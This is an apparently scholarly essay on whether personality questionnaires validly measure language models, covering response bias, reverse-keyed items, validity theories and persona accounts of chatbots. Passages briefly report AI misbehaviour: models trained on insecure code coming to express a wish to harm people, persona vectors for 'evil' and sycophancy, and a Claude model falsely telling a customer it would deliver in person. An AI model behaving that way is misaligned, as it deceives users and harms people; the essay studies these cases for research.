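The IPIP-NEO's neuroticism scale has 60 items, of which 27 (45 per cent) are reverse-keyed, so its ordinary scoring already removes nearly all of the bias from models' scores. The paper's title calls apparent profiles "largely a measurement artifact", which is fair for scores from questionnaires with few reverse-keyed items. On a well-balanced questionnaire the bias cancels out, but the models then hardly differ, and most of them score close to the midpoint.

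### Consistency that depends on the keying

If bias makes the items of a scale agree with one another, the agreement should shrink as the share of reverse-keyed items grows. To test this, Meyer and colleagues added 24 questionnaires and choice tasks that measure willingness to take risks. In a lottery task, a respondent who likes risk should choose the riskier option, whether it is labeled A or B, while a respondent who just likes the letter B will choose B every time. Putting the risky option under A in half the problems therefore serves the same purpose as reverse keying.

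Across all 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated −.95 with the average correlation between items. The models' answers correlated .61 on average on instruments with no or almost no reverse-keyed items, and near zero on balanced ones. The relation was much weaker in people (−.41), whose answers stayed consistent on balanced instruments. The researchers put the questions to the models in ten ways, for instance with the options reversed or earlier items left in view, and the models' correlation with the share of reverse-keyed items stayed between −.83 and −.95.

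On one balanced choice task, α, a measure of consistency, fell to −.52. Bias can make α negative. After the tester reverse-scores the reverse-keyed answers, bias makes items with the same key correlate positively and items with opposite keys correlate negatively. A balanced scale of four items has two pairs with the same key and four with opposite keys, so the average correlation is negative.

A researcher could exploit this bias to make a model appear to have a particular character by choosing which items to include. Item selection can also shift human scores to some extent, but the effect is far larger for most models. The average bias was higher for risk than for personality, at 0.51 on the risk instruments that had enough items of both kinds to compare and 0.30 on the personality scales.

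### Are the best models different?

Among the open models, size made little difference to bias. The correlation between the magnitude of a model's bias and the logarithm of its parameter count ranged from −.14 to −.25 across traits and was never statistically significant. The ten proprietary models were less biased, with an average of 0.23 over personality and risk, compared with 0.48 for the open models. They were no more biased than the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

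Meyer and colleagues also compare models with the average of all the human respondents, and even the proprietary models look clearly more biased than that average. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes the noise in individual answers. But averaging also cancels the real biases of people who lean in opposite directions, so most individual people would look biased by this standard too. The median person is the fairer benchmark, though noise makes individuals look somewhat more biased than they are.

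The figure of 81 to 90 per cent comes from a panel of mostly open models, many of them small, so it shouldn't be quoted for the best current chatbots. The ten proprietary models on their own showed weaker positive correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages. These were still outside the human range, but ten models are too few for a reliable estimate. The researchers tested them in April and May 2026, and later models may be even less biased.

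### What the bias could be

In the larger panel, some models lean toward agreement and others toward disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found the same split on yes-or-no questions, where some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". According to that paper, researchers can often remove such a preference by measuring it on an input without content and correcting for it. Nobody has yet explained why models differ in this way. In 2023, when all three of their models leaned toward agreement, Sühr's group suggested that rewarding chatbots for pleasing people during training could make them agree with everything. This doesn't fit the models in the larger panel that lean toward disagreement.

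Part of the apparent bias could instead be misreading. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, found that several models gave answers close to people's on forward-keyed items but agreed far too often with reverse-keyed ones. This pattern fits a failure to understand reversed or negated statements better than it fits a general habit of agreeing.

The distinction matters because the equation above would count such a mistake as bias. If a model with a real neuroticism of 4.2 reads every reverse-keyed item as forward-keyed, its answers average 4.2 on both kinds. The formulas then give a neutral trait level of 3.0 and a bias of 1.2, although the trait produced every answer.

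Models probably did not misread reversed items often in Meyer and colleagues' study. The correlations barely changed when reverse-keyed items containing a negation were left out. The same pattern appeared in the lottery tasks, where swapping the labels A and B leaves no reversed statement to misread. The direction of a model's bias was also fairly stable across the scales of one questionnaire. If misreading had caused the bias, a model high in agreeableness and low in neuroticism would have shown a positive bias on the agreeableness scale and a negative bias on the neuroticism scale.

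The variance that the equation assigns to the trait needs just as much scrutiny. It includes any habit of giving admirable answers, which balanced keying doesn't cancel, and any effect of having memorised the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined whether models have memorised the items and scoring of common inventories and can produce a target score on request, and found most of them contaminated in this sense. Meyer and colleagues suggest that familiarity may also explain why models are less biased on personality scales than on risk scales, since the training data probably contain more about personality tests.

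Unless misreading is common, the trait contributes at most 10 to 19 per cent of the differences between these models' answers, which is the share that remains after accounting for bias.

### Many models, few differences

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, assessed the content of five Big Five inventories and gave the best one to 244 models from 49 families. The original items were not suitable for language models, but items that the researchers had adapted for them could be. Unsuitable items, such as statements about parties and untidy bedrooms, therefore cannot explain all of the questionnaire's failures.

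Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores, but a test that averaged many answers could still tell the models apart. If the other 97 per cent were unrelated noise in single answers, averaging 100 answers per model would give scores in which .03/(.03 + .0097), or 76 per cent, of the variance came from the models. Shao and colleagues found statistically significant differences between nine models on 19 of 20 dimensions. They compared the models with the variation between repeated runs of the same model, which was small, so modest differences were easy to detect. A significant difference between two models may also come from response bias rather than a trait, since response bias can be stable too.

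Zierahn and colleagues also found that four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of .92 or more. Two scales that correlate .92 share 85 per cent of their variance, so reporting them separately adds very little. A tendency to agree or a tendency to give admirable answers could produce such correlations, but the two would affect neuroticism scores differently. On forward-keyed items, a model that agrees with everything scores high on both agreeableness and neuroticism, while a model that gives admirable answers scores high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism.

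Their comparison of base models with instruction-tuned versions supports the second habit, at least as an account of what training does, because alignment training systematically shifted scores toward the socially desirable end. Meyer and colleagues tested only tuned models, so they couldn't see such a shift. Their percentages describe differences between models, and if training moves all models the same way, it changes the panel's average but leaves those differences largely unchanged.

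### A trait that every model shares

Models may vary little because they all have a trait to a similar degree. If all 56 models had an agreeableness of 4.5, the variance of θ would be zero and bias would account for 100 per cent of the differences between their scores. The formula would give the same result if none of them had any agreeableness.

The level of the answers partly distinguishes these cases. Most of the models in Meyer and colleagues' panel had trait estimates near the midpoint, which is hard to reconcile with a strong shared trait. By contrast, most of Shao and colleagues' nine models, all recent commercial or widely deployed ones, scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness, and low on dominance and sadistic impulses. Shao and colleagues call this an "alignment-shaped" response tendency rather than a personality.

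In *LLMs Aren't Human*, an earlier paper, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reviewed many studies with similar results and drew a stronger conclusion. They list six features that define personality traits in psychology, one of which is that traits describe how individuals differ. A profile that nearly all models share does not describe such differences, so they count it as evidence against the claim that models have personalities.

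This is a reasonable point about the word "personality", but it doesn't show that the models lack a common disposition. If every chatbot on the market were patient with rude customers, no company could use patience to choose between them, but customers would still benefit from it. Researchers could test whether a shared disposition explains the scores by comparing tuned models with base models, but they would have to show that training changed behaviour as well as self-descriptions.

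### When the fault may lie in the instrument

A human questionnaire could also miss differences that are really there. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for such differences without using a personality test. They had ten open models rate over 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how exciting, concrete or moral each word is, and repeated the ratings five times. They then split each rating into parts:

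yᵢⱼₖ = μ + τᵢ + βⱼ + ιᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

The overall average is μ, and τᵢ is how far the models as a group place word i above or below it. βⱼ is the bias of model j, which raises or lowers all its ratings, so a model that rates every word one point too exciting has a large β. The term of interest is ιᵢⱼ, model j's own consistent deviation on word i. For example, ι is large for "wolf" and "wedding" if a model repeatedly rates "wolf" as more exciting and "wedding" as less exciting than the other models do. The noise in one repetition is εᵢⱼₖ.

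On average, ι accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance, ranging from 4.8 per cent for how pleasant a word is to 34 per cent for whether models associate the word with men or women. In simulated data without such individual views, ι never exceeded 0.033 per cent. A model's own peculiarities on thirteen of the qualities also predicted its peculiarities on the fourteenth better than another model's peculiarities did. So models differ in ways that neither noise nor a uniform bias can explain.

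These differences are far from established as traits, because nobody knows whether a model that rates "wolf" as unusually exciting also behaves unusually in any situation that matters. Kriegmair and Wulff leave that question open, but their study does show that bias can dominate the questionnaire without the models being otherwise alike.

Contreras tried a more direct remedy and wrote new items about chatbots' own habits. The answers formed five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Their structure was nearly identical in two separate halves of the data, and it mostly held when he left out each developer's models in turn. A general habit of agreeing would make all five scales rise and fall together, but guardedness was almost unrelated to the other four, so something more specific than a uniform bias shaped the answers.

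Even so, the scales did poorly outside the questionnaire. Contreras also wrote items that describe a situation and offer four possible actions. The 25 models' rankings on these items were unrelated to their rankings on the direct statements for the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −.07. Only self-reported verbosity showed much agreement with human ratings (.40), and even it hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (.12). Better items can thus produce a clean structure that still depends on the form of the question.

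*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reports similar evidence for the Big Five. In eight models, the rank order of a model's traits agreed well within one method of measurement (.77) but poorly between a questionnaire and a method based on the probabilities the model assigns to various replies (.19). Ranking five traits gives only a crude correlation, but the difference was statistically significant.

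### Four readings of the same numbers

Cronbach and Meehl would treat the bias as variance that can't belong to the construct, as they did the habit of answering "probably true". On a scale with only forward-keyed items, at most 16 per cent of the systematic variance in these models' neuroticism scores could reflect neuroticism. Cronbach and Meehl would regard the collapse of four traits into one as a failed prediction. The problem could lie in the questionnaire or in applying Big Five theory to models.

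Messick would call the bias construct-irrelevant variance and would object to reporting five scores when the answers support only one or two. He would credit Zierahn and colleagues with finding suitable items, but suitable items don't justify the scoring when the structure of the answers contradicts it.

For Kane, whether scores are valid depends on the claim they are used to support. They don't support the claim that one model is more neurotic than another if the models' order changes when the tester swaps forward-keyed items for reverse-keyed ones. They may still support the claim that a set of answers identifies a model, because a stable bias is as useful for that purpose as a trait would be.

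Borsboom and his colleagues would find shares of variance least decisive, because these can't show whether neuroticism exists in models or affects their answers. An experiment might show this if researchers could make a model more neurotic without mentioning the trait or the test. If neuroticism affects the answers, the difference between the model's answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items should then grow, while their sum stays the same.

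## Choosing an account when there is no theory of what the model is

Freiesleben gives the most direct comparison of these accounts for language models. He treats Messick and Kane as defenders of a single "inferential" account, which leaves three candidates, and he prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks. But he writes about capabilities such as reasoning, and parts of his case are weaker for personality.

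### Why Freiesleben prefers networks

He thinks the causal account is too demanding because it requires the attribute to exist. In people, reasoning is at least plausibly connected to biological and cognitive mechanisms. In a language model, it is unclear what possessing reasoning would mean beyond behaving in ways that resemble it. Anyone who thinks models possess it has to supply strong evidence.

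Freiesleben considers three replies that a causal realist could make:

- Researchers may find the capability inside the model. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, has had some success. Freiesleben answers that its results mostly concern narrow matters, such as how models represent Paris or the Golden Gate Bridge, or how they add numbers. Nobody has mapped internal structures reliably onto anything as broad as reasoning.
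- If the capability doesn't exist in models, we should use the word only for people. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because people use capability words to describe, predict and evaluate what models do, and the words can be useful for that whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to them.
- The capability may simply be the behaviour. But doing well on one kind of task generally doesn't cause a model to do well on another. Without causes, the realist has only a statistical description of which behaviours go together, which is much the same as a network.

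He objects that the inferential account explains how to justify a conclusion about reasoning but offers little help in working out what reasoning is. This matters less for a narrow construct such as accuracy in weather forecasting, but Kane himself says that the tester usually needs a network for broad constructs.

Critics of networks object that correlations are never enough to show what a test measures. Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, it will produce systematic correlations, so a network that fits the data is at least necessary. He adds that even if no such structure exists, the fit gives some reason to use psychological words. The first argument holds only if the models differ in the attribute.

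### From a network to a benchmark

Freiesleben turns his preference into a procedure with four steps, and illustrates it with reasoning:

1. **Define the network.** The researcher lists the tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and gives each a weight. The researcher also states how reasoning should relate to other capabilities. Freiesleben borrows these relations from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities above them and a general factor, *g*, at the top. He expects reasoning to go with working memory and to be independent of emotional intelligence.
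2. **Design a benchmark for each task.** The items should represent the task and be absent from the training data. Two independent benchmarks for the same task should agree, and scores should predict any outcome for which people intend to use them.
3. **Check the correlations.** The researcher combines the task scores into a reasoning score, computes it for many models, and checks whether it correlates with the other capabilities as the network says.
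4. **Resolve the conflicts.** If a prediction fails, the researcher revises the benchmarks or the network and tries again.

If the results all agree with the nomological network's predictions, the benchmark measures reasoning as that network defines it. Someone who uses a different network has a different concept of reasoning and may reject this conclusion without disputing the data.

When a prediction fails, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because machine learning researchers have only recently begun to validate benchmarks carefully.

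### Does the case carry over to personality?

The second step is harder for personality than for ability. If the task is to continue 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, the only correct answer is 21. Continuing a sequence is a sample of the ability being tested, so a model that reliably continues unfamiliar ones has that ability, however it finds the answers. But the questionnaire item "has a forgiving nature" only describes a trait. No answer to it is correct in itself, and a model can choose 5 on the rating scale without ever forgiving anyone.

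A researcher can avoid this problem by basing the network on observed behaviour. For example, they might give the model scripted disputes and score its responses using a rule for what counts as a compromise. Writing that rule still requires a decision about what agreeableness is.

The human network for personality also describes differences between people. Sühr and colleagues point out that psychologists define personality by how individuals differ in thinking, feeling and behaving. They conclude that the idea doesn't transfer directly to language models without evidence that models generally behave as people do and have internal states that could be called thoughts or feelings. This requirement seems too strict to apply to every trait. Feelings matter a lot to neuroticism, but a model could be conscientious about checking its work whatever it feels.

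Theories of human ability also rest on differences between people. Hood (2008), in *Latent Variable Realism in Psychometrics*, argues that *g* makes sense only as a relation between individuals. But if only one language model existed, it could still solve or fail a syllogism, whereas calling it highly agreeable would mean little without other respondents to compare it with.

Freiesleben's answers to the realist are weaker here as well, because interpretability researchers have already found internal structures for some broad, personality-like tendencies. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reviews work on "persona vectors", which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. When researchers push the activity along one of these directions, the model shows the corresponding trait. Training data and instructions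 can also move a model along them. Sycophancy is a much broader concept than Paris, although this work does not show that agreeableness exists in models or that it produces their questionnaire answers.

Freiesleben's appeal to usefulness also helps personality researchers less than it helps capability researchers. Capability terms may be worth using because they help people predict what models will do, but trait scores have mostly failed to do this.

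### Borrowing a network or learning one

Freiesleben recommends starting from the human network, mainly because readers will understand "reasoning" or "morality" as they do when talking about people. If the researcher's definition matches that understanding, readers' inferences are more likely to be right.

Although Sühr and colleagues oppose giving human tests to models, they agree with him about the use of trait names. They imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose developers say it measures general intelligence because it correlates with other intelligence benchmarks. If those benchmarks actually measure the amount of computation used in training, the correlation counts against that claim. Sühr and colleagues therefore want any test named after a human trait to correlate strongly with indicators of that trait, as the trait's nomological network in humans would predict.

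However, the human network may not fit language models. In people, reasoning and working memory are correlated, but Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some models reason extremely well and have very poor working memory. His advice to question the benchmark first is reasonable at an early stage. It has become harder to follow for personality, because Contreras wrote items specifically for chatbots and Zierahn's group adapted human items for them, and neither change solved the problem. After several such repairs, it makes sense to doubt that the network fits.

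A researcher could instead give many models many tasks and learn the network from the correlations. The network would fit those models well, but its constructs might not be what their names suggest. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) shows how this happens with capabilities. Larger models do better on almost everything, so when researchers apply the factor models used for human abilities to benchmark scores, the main factor is often a stand-in for size. Kearns's statistical model includes size as an influence on capabilities, which influence the scores. It removed the dominant factor and predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately than a method that replaces size with summaries of the models' other benchmark scores.

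For personality, the hidden influence could be how much a developer trained a model on human preferences. Suppose that courtesy and honesty correlate .60 across models, and that each correlates .80 with the amount of such training. The correlation between courtesy and honesty among models with equal training is then

(.60 − .80 × .80) / (1 − .80²) = −.04 / .36 = −.11

A network learned from the raw data would contain a strong positive link between courtesy and honesty, but among equally trained models the link would be slightly negative. The raw link would still help someone guess an unfamiliar model's honesty from its courtesy.

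Freiesleben also mentions extracting a network from the way a model represents the meanings of words. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen 2.5-7B, indicates what this might produce. The researchers started with 77.4 million ratings of fictional characters, which volunteers had made in a public quiz on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". For each pair of traits, they calculated how strongly the ratings correlated across 2,000 characters.

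The researchers then had the model write how characters at each end of a scale would respond to various situations. The difference in the model's average internal activity between the two ends gave a direction for that trait. Comparing the directions showed which traits were close together inside the model. Across 385 traits, or 73,920 pairs, the model's pattern correlated .77 with the human one. Part of the agreement may come from naming well-known characters in the prompts. On the 220 traits for which the researchers could compare the methods, the correlation was .775 with the names and .635 without them.

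This is strong evidence that the model represents traits as related in much the way people believe they are. Geng and colleagues note that the human ratings capture shared impressions of characters, not the characters' true dispositions. The model's directions likewise don't show whether the model is brave or kind, just as a novelist can understand cowardice without being a coward. If a researcher extracted a network from these directions and it matched the human one, the match would only confirm that the model had learned how people talk about character.

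### What a theory of the model would change

A researcher with a theory of what a language model is could work out which links to expect and why. No such theory is established, but some published accounts are specific enough that trait scores mean different things under different accounts.

In *Role play with large language models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot's behaviour as role play, which lets them use everyday psychological words without attributing to the model human characteristics it lacks. On this view, a trait score describes the character the model is playing in a given context, and it may play a different one in another context. Serapio-García and colleagues' simulated respondents would then be a sensible population to study. The strong correlations across them would be evidence about the characters, but not about how the same model behaves in another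 role.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from the text it first trains on. In their account, later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the reply it contains, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

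This would explain why models trained to write insecure code can also start to express a desire to harm people. Someone who slips security flaws into code unasked is probably malicious or careless. If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider harmful behaviour doesn't appear. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a related effect, in which training a model on stories about human characters can transfer their traits to the Assistant, although the stories contain no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like.

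The account makes testable predictions about agreeableness. If a developer trains a model to forgive customers who pay late, the model should also become more patient with rude customers. The effect should be smaller if the training prompts include an instruction to be lenient, because following an instruction is weaker evidence of character.

We would then have reason to expect the human network to transfer, since the Assistant comes from text about people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, and describes the view that later training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers. But if that view is right, traits that go together in each speaker might not go together in the Assistant. It could be patient with rude customers but quick to blame colleagues, even if few people in the training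 text were like that.

Even if the Assistant has traits, its self-descriptions may be wrong. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that, while running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. They think this happens because the model draws on human characters when it simulates the Assistant. The model could likewise give itself a high rating for "has a forgiving nature" because such a character would. So this account supports attributing traits to chatbots, but not measuring them by questionnaire.

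Philosophers have proposed bearers that last only as long as a conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to conversation-based threads of memory. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, defend a similar view, whose candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. They also take seriously two views that identify minds partly by their personas.

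Jonathan Birch thinks that a persisting character is an illusion even within a single conversation. A model produces each piece of text in a separate pass of computation, and he holds that little except the transcript connects one pass to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that stored internal results also link each pass to earlier ones. By their count, after a hundred pieces of text in Llama 3 70B, the next prediction draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 such links. These links show how a tendency could persist through a conversation, but they don't show that agreeableness does.

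*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) places the character's mental states in the interaction between the user and the model. A score from a conversation with a neutral tester might then describe a different character from the one an angry customer meets.

The main accounts differ in whom a researcher should test:

| Account | What has the trait | Effect of starting a new conversation | Respondents to compare |
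|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | The character that the context calls for | The trait changes if the new context calls for another character | Characters |
| Persona selection | The Assistant that training has refined | The trait mostly remains | Trained models |
| Conversation thread | A virtual entity tied to one conversation | A new respondent begins, perhaps a similar one | Conversations |

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) gives a simple way to separate some of these possibilities. Unless an experimenter intervenes inside the model, any lasting state must come from the context or from the weights, the numbers that training fixed. A state that persists in a new conversation with nothing carried over must therefore come from the weights.

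By this test, some tendencies may belong to the context and others to the weights. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, intentions predicted sycophancy within a conversation but not across separate ones, so whatever linked them was in the context. Stereotyped associations were almost identical across conversations, which suggests that they come from the weights. The test can't show that a persistent tendency belongs to the Assistant, because a bias toward one answer option could also persist across conversations.

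If models do draw on characters from text, psychologists' findings may be the wrong part of the human nomological network to use for predicting their behavior. More agreeable people gave stronger shocks in the Milgram experiment, but when models wrote the Teacher's part, agreeable Teachers stopped earlier. A reader of stories would probably expect kind characters to stop. Researchers could look for other traits where popular beliefs contradict the evidence about people, and check whether models follow the beliefs or the evidence.

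The persona account can also explain away failed predictions. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that answered "No" when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, and then contradicted itself. They suggest that the model was simulating a plausible character, but doing it badly. That may be right, but the same explanation could excuse almost any failure of an agreeableness score to predict behaviour, unless the researcher says beforehand which failures would count against the account.

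They are also unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a message in which a user flipped a coin to choose between two tasks. It gave a probability of 88 per cent to "heads", which led to the task it normally prefers, and 1 per cent to "tails". The base model usually gave the two sides about equal probability. The preference therefore affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice, which a researcher who tested only the Assistant's replies would miss.

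### Four ways to proceed without a theory

Suppose that model A averages 4.4 on the agreeableness scale and model B 3.9, and that A offers a compromise in 80 of 100 scripted disputes and B in 60. Researchers could describe these invented results in four ways:

| Response to the missing theory | What the researcher could write | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Import the human network | "A is more agreeable than B, so it should also be less aggressive" | The human links may not hold for models |
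| Treat the trait as an inductive summary | "A's answers and compromises belong to a cluster, and we predict that A will also apologise more" | The cluster may come from training habits or response bias |
| Claim only an observable tendency | "A compromises more often than B in disputes of this kind" | Readers may expect the same in other situations |
| Withhold trait language | "A and B gave different answers to a questionnaire written for people" | Researchers may fail to name a real and useful pattern |

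Importing the human network permits the boldest predictions about models, so it is useful for generating hypotheses as long as someone tests them. It is a poor basis for reporting results, because readers who see the word "agreeable" may assume links that several studies have already failed to find.

An inductive summary lets the researcher drop those links and keep the ones that hold. It suits an early stage of research, when nobody knows what causes a pattern. But the cluster must include behaviour outside the questionnaire, and its name should be no broader than the evidence supports. "Accommodating in disputes" would be safer than "agreeable" until the cluster predicts how a model behaves in other situations.

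The claim about disputes needs the least theory. If the 100 disputes are a random sample of disputes of the relevant kind, the difference of 20 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 32 points. A company can use this result without the questionnaire, but only for disputes of that kind.

Withholding trait language is closest to the position of Sühr and colleagues, who want researchers to find the dimensions on which models actually differ and define new constructs for them. They worry about scientific error, and also about legal responsibility, because companies may find it easier to shift blame for harm onto their models if the public thinks chatbots have personalities. New terms reduce this risk, but the constructs they name still need validation, as Contreras's chatbot scales show.

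For a published comparison of models, the observable claim is the best default. Researchers who want to explain the difference can propose a cluster and test its predictions on new models. They should use human trait words only after the particular links that readers will infer from those words have passed such tests. Freiesleben's procedure is most useful at that stage, because it requires researchers to write those links down.

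### Are the accounts complementary?

The choice may be less stark if the accounts answer different questions. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, calls Messick's approach and the causal account "potentially complementary". The causal account defines validity and specifies what must exist for a test to be valid, and Messick's approach provides methods for finding out whether it does. Together they cover both parts of psychometric realism, which Hathcoat describes as the view that psychological attributes exist and that we can justify claims about their existence.

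Hood's earlier dissertation shows that part of the dispute is only about words. Consider three statements:

- T: The test is valid for agreeableness.
- P: The interpretation "this test measures agreeableness" is valid.
- S: It is true that this test measures agreeableness.

If a test is valid exactly when some condition holds, and the interpretation of its scores is valid exactly when that same condition holds, then it makes no logical difference which of the two we call valid. But Hood doubts that Messick would accept the second claim, because an interpretation can have strong support and still be false. The important difference is between an interpretation being true and being well supported, and one can care about both.

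In his dissertation, Hood prefers the causal account, so he is less even-handed than the word "complementary" suggests. He complains that Messick never specifies how much evidence makes an interpretation valid. The causal account doesn't specify this either, but Hood thinks the gap matters less there because that account doesn't define validity by evidence.

Hood also looks for a standard of evidence that would suit the causal account. He considers the philosopher Ian Hacking's proposal that we may believe in an unobservable thing once scientists can use it as a tool to investigate something more hypothetical, as physicists do when they manipulate electrons. Hood can't find a comparable use of general intelligence. He also notes an objection that experimenters need some theory to know what they are manipulating.

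Language models may come closer to meeting Hacking's standard than people do, because researchers can strengthen a persona vector and see what else changes. They have also used such structures to study why narrow training has broad effects. The objection about theory still applies, since an experimenter may have strengthened kindness or only a tendency to write kind-sounding text, and needs further predictions to tell which.

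Hood's division of labour removes much of the conflict, but a realist still has to specify which attribute must exist, and someone collecting evidence still needs to know what the evidence is about. "Agreeableness" in a language model doesn't yet have a clear enough meaning for either purpose. Freiesleben mentions a wider arrangement that would supply the missing meaning, in which networks provide the theory of the construct, the inferential account covers the use of scores, and the causal account adds a causal interpretation where possible.

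Some disagreement remains even then. Suppose a model's courtesy, patience and willingness to compromise turn out to come from three unrelated sets of training examples, and their average predicts customer satisfaction very well. Kane could accept the average as a valid basis for choosing a chatbot, and Messick could accept the construct as a useful summary. Borsboom and colleagues would consider the average an index rather than a measurement, because no single attribute produces the three behaviours.

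This disagreement affects how a developer would train the model. If one attribute produces courtesy, patience and compromise, strengthening it should increase all three. If the average is only an index, the developer may have to train each behaviour separately. Existing scores may predict satisfaction equally well in both cases, so the developer would need an experiment to find out which is true.

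Researchers can run such an experiment without first accepting realism. Peterson reports in *Methodological empiricism and the choice of measurement models in social sciences* that Hood later argued that choosing a model in which a latent variable produces the answers doesn't necessarily commit a researcher to the variable's existence. A researcher can therefore use the model to predict how changing one behaviour will affect the others, and abandon the model if the prediction fails.
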